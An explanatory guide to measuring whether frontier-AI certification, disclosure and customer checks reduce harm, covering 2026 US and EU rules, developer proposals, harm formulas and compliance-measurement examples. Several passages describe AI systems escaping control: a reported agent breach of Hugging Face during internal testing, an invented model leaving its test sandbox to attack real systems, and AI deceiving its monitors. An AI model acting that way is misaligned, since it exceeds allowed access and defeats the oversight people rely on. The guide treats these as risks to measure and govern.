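# How to Measure Whether AI Model Certification and Customer Checks Prevent Harm

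## What certification, disclosure and customer checks are meant to prevent

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them using very large amounts of computing power. A model that helps a biologist plan an experiment or a programmer find a software flaw may also help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. Since 2024, governments in Europe and the United States have written or proposed rules to prevent such misuse. The rules use four instruments: pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model before its release; certification, in which an outside body finds that a model or its developer meets stated requirements; disclosure, which requires developers to publish or report what they know; and customer checks, which cover who may use the technology and for what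 (banks call these know-your-customer, or KYC, checks). These duties and the bodies that enforce them make up a regime.

Companies can follow every rule without preventing any harm. A developer may run every test the law requires and still release a dangerous model. The tests may miss the danger, or a person whom one company turns away may find the same help elsewhere. An assessor therefore first needs to know which harm certification, disclosure and customer checks are each meant to prevent, how they are meant to prevent it, and who has the power to act on a bad result.

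### The four instruments

In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers try to establish what a model can do, how it behaves, and whether its safeguards work. Safeguards include trained refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and monitoring of use. Testers might ask the model for help with a difficult step in producing a toxin, or have it attack a simulated company network. A test prevents harm only if a bad result leads someone to delay the model, strengthen its safeguards or limit who gets it. In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to submit new models to it before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, and OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements in 2024.

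Certification adds an outside judgement, either of whether a developer followed its own safety framework or of whether that framework is good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, separates the two. Large developers would hire a third party every year to audit whether they followed their own framework. The very largest would also retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. A developer whose framework sets a lax threshold for biological capability could pass the audit but fail the assessment. The bill treats risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model could pass even the stricter assessment while carrying a known risk.

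"Certification" also has a weaker meaning. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes an "annual certification" in which developers attest to a government agency that they have complied with their own frameworks. An assessor should count this kind of self-declaration, even with penalties for lying, separately from a finding by an outside party.

Disclosure covers safety frameworks, reports on each new model (often called system cards), and prompt reports to government when something goes wrong. It prevents harm less directly than the other three measures. Publication lets outside researchers spot weak tests, lets a regulator or court hold the company to what it published, and may make managers more careful because others will read the result. Anthropic concedes in its own framework that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI.

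Cloud providers and model developers can carry out different kinds of customer checks. A cloud provider can check who rents computing power. Training a large model, or running a downloaded one at scale, takes many specialised chips, which people usually rent. A model developer can verify a customer's identity, decide what that customer may do, and then watch for misuse. Some developers keep a restricted tier, a version with fewer safeguards or stronger capabilities, for approved customers only. Anthropic released its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 and announced an expansion to 200 in June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

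Checks by cloud providers and checks by model developers miss different things. A cloud provider knows the customer's account, payment and volume of computation, but usually little about the content of the work. A developer can read the requests that reach its own servers. If it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it knows nothing about the people who run that model on their own hardware.

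Cloud companies' legal duties have come mainly from national security and export policy. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the department issued an interim rule on a loophole through which Chinese AI developers had rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later the department put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, on its trade blacklist. As the case illustrates, customer checks are difficult partly because the firm that signs the contract may be acting for someone else.

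### The harms they target

Anthropic's framework focuses on four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. In the first two, a model could give people help they could not easily get otherwise. Loss of control means an AI system acting outside the control of its developer or user, for example by deceiving the people who monitor it. Automated research and development, also called recursive self-improvement, means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. Anthropic includes it because it could speed up or amplify the other three risks.

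OpenAI's own plan, published the same month, has a similar list that also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary on that plan for the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) points out that these lists omit privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. A regime built on such lists could prevent every harm it targets and still leave most everyday complaints about AI unresolved.

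The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anyone counting catastrophic incidents under this definition would therefore exclude fifty separate ransomware attacks that each cost $30 million, even though they would do $1.5 billion of damage in total. The bill's definition also omits automated AI research, except where it leads to one of the listed harms.

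The harms in all these lists are either misuse, in which a person does harm with a model's help, or harm that originates with the system itself. Customer checks act mainly on misuse. They can keep someone planning a poisoning away from a capable model, but they do nothing about a model that misbehaves when an honest customer uses it, or one that has no customers yet. Automated research, for example, happens largely inside the developer's company, before there are any customers to check.

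In a July 2026 incident disclosed by OpenAI, an autonomous agent built on its models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal evaluation with a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). No customer check could have prevented a breach that began in pre-release testing. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, so it would probably not have applied to this breach. The FRONTIER Act goes further by extending both outside assessment and emergency orders to a developer's internal use of its models.

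### The law in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States had a voluntary federal arrangement, binding laws in a few states, and many bills before Congress.

The federal arrangement rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Developers may submit a model to the government, and agencies then measure its cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark. If the director of the National Security Agency designates it a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Earlier drafts reportedly set 90 days, according to Mondaq. Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together, which is a kind of customer check, but the order gives no criteria for the choice. The designation covers cyber risk but not biological weapons. The National Law Review's *Balancing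 Innovation and Risk* stresses that the order must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell what the testing involved.

The White House Accord followed on 29 September, when the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that month that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

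State law does impose binding requirements. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in October 2026. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations and put their heaviest duties on large developers, who must publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three in detail. Only Illinois's SB 315 also requires an independent audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

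Two other California bills, both from 2025, dealt with AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct.

US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It combined disclosure and licensed verifiers with a three-year bar on state laws that regulate the development of AI models. In July they introduced the frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill includes a federal emergency power that summaries of the June draft do not mention. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend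 or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect at once and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. An order could also cut off only certain categories of user, so the power could work as a government-imposed customer check, although the bill contains no general duty to verify customers.

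None of this is settled. Trahan is reworking the bill, perhaps without Obernolte. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only weaker state laws and would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. On 19 November three House members outlined a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, with its own emergency authority over dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework is the most demanding, requiring federal approval before high-risk systems are released (Broadband Breakfast,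 *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Democrats take over both chambers in January, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

The European Union already has the power that American legislators are debating. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval before putting a model on sale. Articles 92 and 93 allow the European Commission to run its own evaluations and to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that do not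 comply.

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers | Does the duty bind? | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Developers who volunteer their models | No | No |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | Six companies | No | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, mainly large ones | Yes | No approval step; penalties afterwards |
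| New York RAISE Act | Effective January 2027 | Much the same | Yes | No approval step; penalties afterwards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed the legislature in 2026 | Much the same, with outside audits | Yes, once effective | No approval step; penalties afterwards |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in revenue | It would | No approval step; attorneys general could seek injunctions |
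| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, under revision | Three tiers of developer, by computing power, revenue and spending | It would | Yes, the Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act | In force | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Yes, the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's

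Two developers proposed plans in June 2026 that differ on the last column of that table. OpenAI wants Congress to require evaluation by CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's staffing and tools allowed. If the agency were slow, it would in practice be no check on developers. The consequences would have to come from elsewhere, mainly from legal liability for severe harm. OpenAI's plan supports such liability in principle, but Khan objects that it does so in a single sentence and leaves Congress to turn it into a usable standard.

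Eight days later, Anthropic argued that there should ultimately be some way "to block or deter deployment" of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and proposed several options. In the main one, an agency checks the published reports for any of four violations: the required documents are missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator lacked time or access, or the assessment found a significant catastrophic risk despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To guard against overreach, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for each remedy. They could also let it act only on those four violations, and not on its own view of the risk.

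By November Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could halt a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary would issue the order and the courts would mostly review it later.

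The two plans would fail in different ways. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could correctly identify a dangerous model and the developer could still release it, so an assessor would have to track what companies did after bad results. Anthropic's plan limits the agency's discretion, so it relies heavily on the outside evaluator. If a qualified evaluator with proper access misses a danger, the agency has no grounds to act, so an assessor would have to measure how often evaluators miss dangers.

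### Four terms for measuring the result

That last error is a missed danger (a false negative), in which a check lets through a dangerous model or a malicious customer. The opposite error is a wrongful refusal (a false positive), in which the check stops a safe model or a legitimate customer. Making a check stricter usually reduces missed dangers but increases wrongful refusals. How much each error matters also depends on the base rate, the share of models or customers that are dangerous before anyone checks them.

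Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people apply for a restricted tier and 10 of them are malicious, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The developer's check catches nine of the ten but also wrongly stops 1% of everybody else, or about 1,000 people. Of the roughly 1,009 people the company turns away, fewer than 1 in 100 meant any harm. The company could truthfully report "over a thousand suspicious applicants blocked", but that figure would be very little evidence of safety.

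Model certification is hard to assess because the numbers are small. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs at present. If they released 30 covered models in a year and one was dangerous, a year without a disaster could mean that the evaluation worked, or that the dangerous model got through and nobody had yet misused it.

The fourth term is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the regime. Suppose four of the nine malicious applicants would have failed even with the model's help, and three others go on to get equally good help from an open-weight model. The check then correctly refused nine people but prevented only two attacks. The developer can count its refusals, but it cannot observe which applicants would have failed anyway, and it will probably never learn which ones got help elsewhere.

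## How to state the aim so that evidence could count against it

Nobody can observe what would have happened without certification and customer checks, so no result can disprove a promise to "make AI safer". Supporters can read a quiet year as success and a bad year as proof that things would have been worse without these measures. Before any results arrive, an assessor therefore has to restate the promise as a claim that could prove false.

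### The five parts of a claim

A testable claim names a harm, a population, a baseline, a minimum worthwhile effect and a date. The harm should be an event that two people working separately would count the same way, such as a ransomware attack that costs a hospital more than $100,000. The population includes both the possible victims and the AI models involved, which are harder to define. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that the unit in drug regulation is the molecule, and lists the difficulty of defining the product among the reasons drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly. The assessor must decide in advance whether a model that its developer changes after release counts as a new model.

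The baseline is the level of harm to expect without the regime. The minimum worthwhile effect is the smallest reduction in harm that would justify the regime's cost. Without it, supporters could claim success for one fewer attack. The date is needed because people could otherwise say indefinitely that the benefits are still to come.

A numerical aim is easier to test than a vague one. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to falsify than a prediction that it will rise tenfold, which anyone can compare with yearly loss estimates. The paper cites aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

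Some AI forecasts already come close to this standard. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The question also specified the year, 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

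Even so, counting epidemics would hardly test that forecast. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is a constant 0.3%, and 86% if it is a constant 1.5%, so ten years without one would barely help anyone choose between the two figures. For very rare harms, the assessor therefore also needs claims about earlier steps that happen often enough to measure.

Current proposals often fail to specify the harm, the first of the five parts. Khan complains that OpenAI's plan never defines "severe risk", although its evaluation duties, whistleblower protections and liability rules all depend on the term. "Critical safety incident" has the same problem. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. The FRONTIER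 Act does better by setting thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, but someone must still judge whether a model "materially contributes" to the harm.

Lawmakers have a reason to keep such terms loose, because a regulator may need to act on a danger that nobody foresaw. An assessor doesn't need that flexibility and can publish a fixed working definition to count by, while the law keeps its looser term. Putting numbers in an aim is not enough either. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) includes a scale for scoring policies that runs from no quantifiable objectives to "all key objectives" clearly defined and quantifiable. A law whose only objective was to test every covered model within 30 days could score well on that scale even if the objective had no link to harm.

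### From attempts to losses

The link to harm is a chain of events, and writing it as a formula shows where a regime could break it. For misuse:

**expected harm = attempts × chance of obtaining the capability × added chance of success from the model × loss per success**

Attempts are the number of times a year somebody tries to cause the harm. The chance of obtaining the capability is the share of those attempts in which the attacker gets working access to what the model can do, by passing a customer check, defeating a safeguard or downloading the model. The added chance of success is the chance that an attack succeeds with the model minus the chance that it succeeds without it. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time without the model and 15% with it, the model adds 10 percentage points.

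If N is the number of attempts, g the chance of obtaining the capability, p₀ and p₁ the chances of success without and with the model, and L the loss, then total expected harm is N × [p₀ + g × (p₁ − p₀)] × L. Of this, N × p₀ × L would happen anyway. Subtracting it leaves N × g × (p₁ − p₀) × L, which is the formula above. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a similar subtraction, in which the developer estimates the risk if it never releases an AI assistant and the risk if it releases the assistant with safeguards, then takes the difference. The second estimate depends on how much time a user would have to spend looking for holes in the safeguards, and on whether that effort would put the user off.

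*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to fill in such a chain. It models nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. An attacker has to succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. An AI model that raises the chance of success at one step from 10% to 50% makes the whole attack five times as likely to succeed, while raising another step from 90% to 99% makes it only a tenth more likely. An evaluator who does not know where attackers usually fail may therefore test the wrong skill.

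Two of the study's choices suit its question of how much AI adds to cyber risk, but would mislead someone judging a regime. First, the study's baseline comes mostly from data from before attackers widely used AI. Someone assessing a regime has to measure what the controlled model adds to the tools attackers would otherwise have, including other AI models. Otherwise the regime gets credit for preventing attacks that a free alternative still makes possible. Second, the study assumes that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities, which amounts to setting g at 100%. Customer checks work by lowering g, so the study cannot show whether they help.

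AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and each of the four factors contributed to the increase in at least one scenario. So a capable model may attract new attackers or make each attack more damaging. When it does, the assessor should calculate total harm with and without the model, because the short formula assumes that the number of attempts and the loss per attack stay constant.

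Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some comparisons don't need the quantities. If customer checks cut g from 40% to 10% and nothing else changes, they remove three-quarters of the added harm, whatever the number of attempts or the loss per attack. The assessor still needs both numbers to judge whether the reduction is worth the cost.

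Customer checks may also reduce attempts, if some criminals do not bother to apply. Pre-deployment evaluation does not change any of the factors by itself. It estimates the added chance of success, and the developer must then lower either that chance or the chance of obtaining the capability. Certification pressures the developer to do so. Disclosure acts partly at the end of the chain, because a prompt incident report lets other possible victims fix the flaw, which makes the next attack less likely to succeed or less harmful.

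For harm by the system itself, there is no attacker to stop, and the chain is shorter:

**expected harm = runs × chance of an unsafe action × damage**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers run an AI agent two million times a year, that one run in 100,000 ends in an unsafe action, and that each such action costs $50,000. The expected harm is 20 unsafe actions and $1 million a year. If the developer halves the failure rate while use grows fourfold, it can truthfully say the model is safer even though the expected harm has doubled. Evaluation, certification and better safeguards can lower the chance of an unsafe action, and limits on what the agent can access can lower the damage, but checking the identity of honest customers doesn't reduce the expected harm.

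The middle factor is the hardest to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from benchmarks, the standard tasks developers use to compare models. The analysis found no questions that covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Good scores on those benchmarks therefore cannot support a developer's claim about loss of control. Developers and government testers also use other kinds of test, which may cover these behaviours.

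### Four levels of measure

An assessor can collect evidence at four levels. Activity measures count work done, such as applications reviewed or models tested. Compliance measures record whether people followed the rules, such as whether a developer published its safety framework on time. Control measures show how well a check performs when somebody tests it, such as how often a tester with a false identity gets through. Outcome measures count the harm itself.

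Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, because each step up depends on an assumption that the lower measure does not test. Staff can review thousands of applications carelessly. They can follow the review procedure and still accept forged documents. They can also catch every forgery without reducing the number of attacks, because attackers buy access from an approved customer.

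Researchers have concentrated on what is easiest to measure. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 articles. More than half assessed the model and over 40% assessed its output (some did both), but only a quarter assessed how users and outputs interact. Many had no link to the place where people experience harm, and no guidance on what score should prompt a change. The measures mainly covered fairness, transparency, privacy and trust, but developers' safety frameworks have a similar gap. Murray and colleagues observe in their methodology paper that the frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but none for the resulting risk.

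A change at one level also does not produce a proportional change at another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts about a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future repeat of the trial found that a model made people five times as successful. This is a judgement, not an observation, but it shows why it would be misleading to report a fivefold gain in a laboratory as a fivefold gain in danger.

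Measures also get worse once people have a reason to improve the score, an effect known as Goodhart's law. When developers train models on a benchmark's questions, scores rise until the benchmark no longer separates strong models from weak ones. A company that faces fines for missing a suspicious customer has a reason to report every borderline case, which raises the number of reports and makes each one less useful. Activity and compliance measures are especially vulnerable to this because the company that benefits from a good number usually produces it. Unannounced tests by outsiders are harder to prepare for.

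### What separate ratings showed about money laundering

Anti-money-laundering inspectors have rated compliance and results separately since the round of inspections that began in 2013. The inspections use standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. Officials from other governments rate each country on technical compliance, which is whether its laws and institutions meet each of FATF's 40 recommendations. They also rate its effectiveness, which is how far it achieves 11 goals, such as understanding its own laundering risks and acting on them. A country with an excellent law that nobody enforces can therefore pass on compliance but fail on effectiveness.

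FATF (2022) reported that 76% of the 120 countries assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but only 21% reached a high or substantial level of effectiveness. Among FATF's own members, 85% had satisfactory laws and 43% reached that level of effectiveness. For rules on disclosing who really owns a company, 52% of countries had adequate laws and 9% applied them effectively. FATF blamed a "tick box" approach. If it had rated only laws, it would have reported a gain of 40 percentage points without showing how few countries were effective.

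Some of the gap comes from timing, because FATF updated the compliance ratings when countries fixed their laws after an inspection but took the effectiveness ratings from the original inspections. Compliance with the recommendation on assessing risk rose from just over 50% to 75% through these updates alone. Countries' practice may also have improved after their inspections, but the effectiveness ratings would not reflect that.

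Preparation for the inspection also affected what inspectors saw. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished a risk assessment within the year before the inspectors arrived, and for more than half it was their first. FATF treats this as evidence that inspections push governments to act, which is plausible, but it also means that many governments had not had time to act on their assessments before the inspection.

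An AI regime could easily copy this method by publishing two ratings for every duty, one for compliance and one for effectiveness, but it should not treat the second as a count of harm. FATF's effectiveness ratings are expert judgements about whether a system achieves its goals, and a country can earn a good one without anyone knowing how much money criminals laundered there. The ratings therefore fall somewhere between measuring controls and measuring outcomes. For its next round, FATF plans to inspect countries more often and focus its follow-up on results.

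### The premises behind customer checks

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists eight premises behind know-your-customer rules and argues that most do not hold for AI. The list is useful even to people who reject that conclusion, because most of the premises are steps in a chain of reasoning, and evidence could refute each of those steps.

| Premise | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
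| 1. People are generally free to trade, and companies decide what records to keep | An existing law already requires the same records |
| 2. Some classes of transaction carry a higher risk of crime | Confirmed misuse is no more common among cyber customers than among others |
| 3. Other remedies are unavailable or inadequate | Tougher penalties, better enforcement or better defences cut attacks as much for less money |
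| 4. Reducing the risk requires knowing more about the customer | Staff who see only how customers use the model catch as many malicious ones as staff who also know their identity |
| 5. Companies can tell precisely when a customer makes a risky transaction | Testers with false cover stories pass as often as honest applicants |
| 6. Companies collect only what they need, or do not misuse the rest | Auditors find sensitive data that no reviewer needed, and staff misuse it |
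| 7. Detection leads to enforcement | Authorities act on almost none of the cases that companies refer |
| 8. Enforcement serves the common interest | Penalties fall mainly on start-ups, or misuse moves elsewhere without falling |

The first is more a premise about American law than a prediction, and Cato does not dispute it. On the third, Cato argues that governments should try stiffer penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security before imposing customer checks, because nobody has tested these alternatives rigorously. But that lack of evidence gives no more reason to expect the alternatives to work than to expect customer checks to work. A fair test would compare the two on the same outcome.

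The disagreement matters most for the fourth and fifth premises. Cato imagines a tester working for a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang who type the same request. Nobody can tell them apart without knowing more about them, which is a good argument for the fourth premise. Cato elsewhere doubts that premise because of bank reporting, where 28 million reports in one year led to only 275 tax-agency investigations. Its stronger objection is to the fifth premise. It predicts that honest firms will describe themselves accurately and criminals will lie, so the check will end up selecting for candour. A company can test this prediction by sending in testers who lie and measuring how often they pass.

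On the sixth premise, Cato warns that a thief could use logs of customers' cyber work to see which firms are probing which systems, and that researchers may stop asking legitimate questions if they know the government might read them. An assessor should count both as harms even if the checks work.

The seventh premise matters less than its place in the list suggests. A bank report prevents little unless somebody investigates it, but a developer that refuses access makes a customer less likely to obtain the capability even if the police never act. Enforcement matters mainly for deterring further attempts. Cato's objections apply most strongly to broad mandates. Cato accepts that checks can make sense when a developer gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems.

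Certification has its own premises. Carpenter and Ezell list what drug approval relies on: regulators can identify the product and the firms that make it, they can see whether testing and development are taking place, and tests can measure the risk. For AI, if a company were found to have developed a powerful model without the regulator's knowledge, that would refute the premise that regulators can see development taking place. A serious harm of a kind that no evaluator had thought to test for would count against the premise that tests can measure the risk.

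### An invented regime for a cyber model

This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose a developer has trained Model C, which finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. The public version refuses to write working attacks. The developer offers a restricted version without this limit to security firms, software makers and hospitals that pass a customer check. The law also requires a pre-deployment evaluation, an outside certificate, a published report on the model and prompt incident reports.

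The regime's first claim, about misuse, is that the customer checks will prevent at least 30 successful ransomware attacks costing more than $100,000 each across 5,000 American hospitals in 2028. The comparison is with the number of such attacks that would have occurred if the developer had sold the restricted tier to anyone who paid. The minimum is 30 because the checks cost $60 million a year and an average successful attack costs $2 million. The assessor must report by 30 June 2029.

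Criminals make 2,000 serious attempts on these hospitals each year. With the other tools available to them, 5% succeed. With the restricted tier, 15% would. If the developer sold to anyone, attackers would have the tier in 40% of attempts, and the assessor expects the check to reduce that to 10%. The added harm is then:

- Without the check: 2,000 × 40% × 10% × $2 million = $160 million, from 80 extra successful attacks.
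- With the check: 2,000 × 10% × 10% × $2 million = $40 million, from 20 extra successful attacks.

The check would prevent 60 attacks, twice the minimum, so the total would fall from 180 to 120. Those 120 include the 100 attacks on hospitals that succeed without Model C's help.

The assessor can also work backwards. If attackers obtained the tier in 25% of attempts instead of 10%, the check would prevent exactly 30 attacks. This gives testers a target before they start, although a binding failure threshold would also have to allow for chance. If somebody releases a weaker open-weight model that raises attackers' success without Model C from 5% to 12%, Model C adds only 3 percentage points and the check prevents 18 attacks. The claim then fails, even though the check keeps out as many criminals as before.

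| Level | Encouraging result | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Staff review 3,000 applications | They approve most of them within minutes |
| Compliance | 99% of files contain every required document | Some of the documents are forged |
| Control | One tester in ten with a false identity gets access | Real attackers buy access from an approved customer |
| Outcome | Hospitals report 120 successful attacks | There would have been 120 without the check |

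The regime needs a second claim for the danger that Model C poses before it has any customers. The developer runs the model 50,000 times a year in security tests. In one of every 10,000 runs, it leaves the test environment and attacks a real system, at an average cost of $1 million. That makes five incidents a year, costing $5 million in total, and the customer check affects neither figure. The claim is that better isolation of the test environment will reduce the rate to one run in 100,000 by the end of 2028.

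Here the assessor could learn a good deal from one year without an incident. Such a year would have a less than 1% chance of occurring at the old rate and about a 61% chance at the new rate. This comparison holds only if the developer's monitoring would detect an escape.

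## How to measure compliance and the quality of disclosure

A compliance rate is the number of companies that did what a rule requires, divided by the number that had to. Researchers can usually count the companies that published a document, but it is harder to find out how many had to, because some disclosure laws leave each company to decide whether it has a duty. A company can also publish every required document on time and still leave out what readers need to judge the danger.

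### The procedure

An assessor can measure both compliance and quality in five steps.

1. List everyone who has a duty. The list has to come from somewhere other than the filings, such as cloud providers' records of large training runs, company accounts and release announcements. It should include models as well as companies.
2. Collect what each company filed and save a dated copy, because companies replace and delete documents.
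3. Score each document against criteria written beforehand. "Describes its safeguards" is too loose. "States how often testers got past the safeguards" is a question that two people will usually answer the same way.
4. Have a second person score a random sample without seeing the first person's scores.
5. Compare the public version with the confidential one. Usually only a regulator, a court or an evaluator bound to secrecy can do this.

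In the fourth step, raw agreement between the scorers can mislead because some of it happens by chance. If each scorer answered "yes" at random to 90% of the questions, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 90% of the time, Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A score that low means the criteria need rewriting.

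### The denominator in New York City

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. Employers may keep using a tool that does badly in the audit, so the law relies almost entirely on disclosure.

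For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers confirmed 18 reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

The researchers refuse to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while the law applies to only one of them. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, points out that the law does not cover employers as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision.

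Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for an employer's silence. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose not to publish. It may have told applicants by email or post, or put the documents where nobody could find them. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider can't tell which reason applies. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers as part of the study, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits.

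Assuming all 18 employers that published an audit had a duty to do so, the compliance rate could be anywhere from 5% (if all 391 employers had that duty) to 100% (if only those 18 did). A longer search does not resolve this uncertainty. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours over more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The 2% is not a compliance rate either, because the law does not cover all such software.

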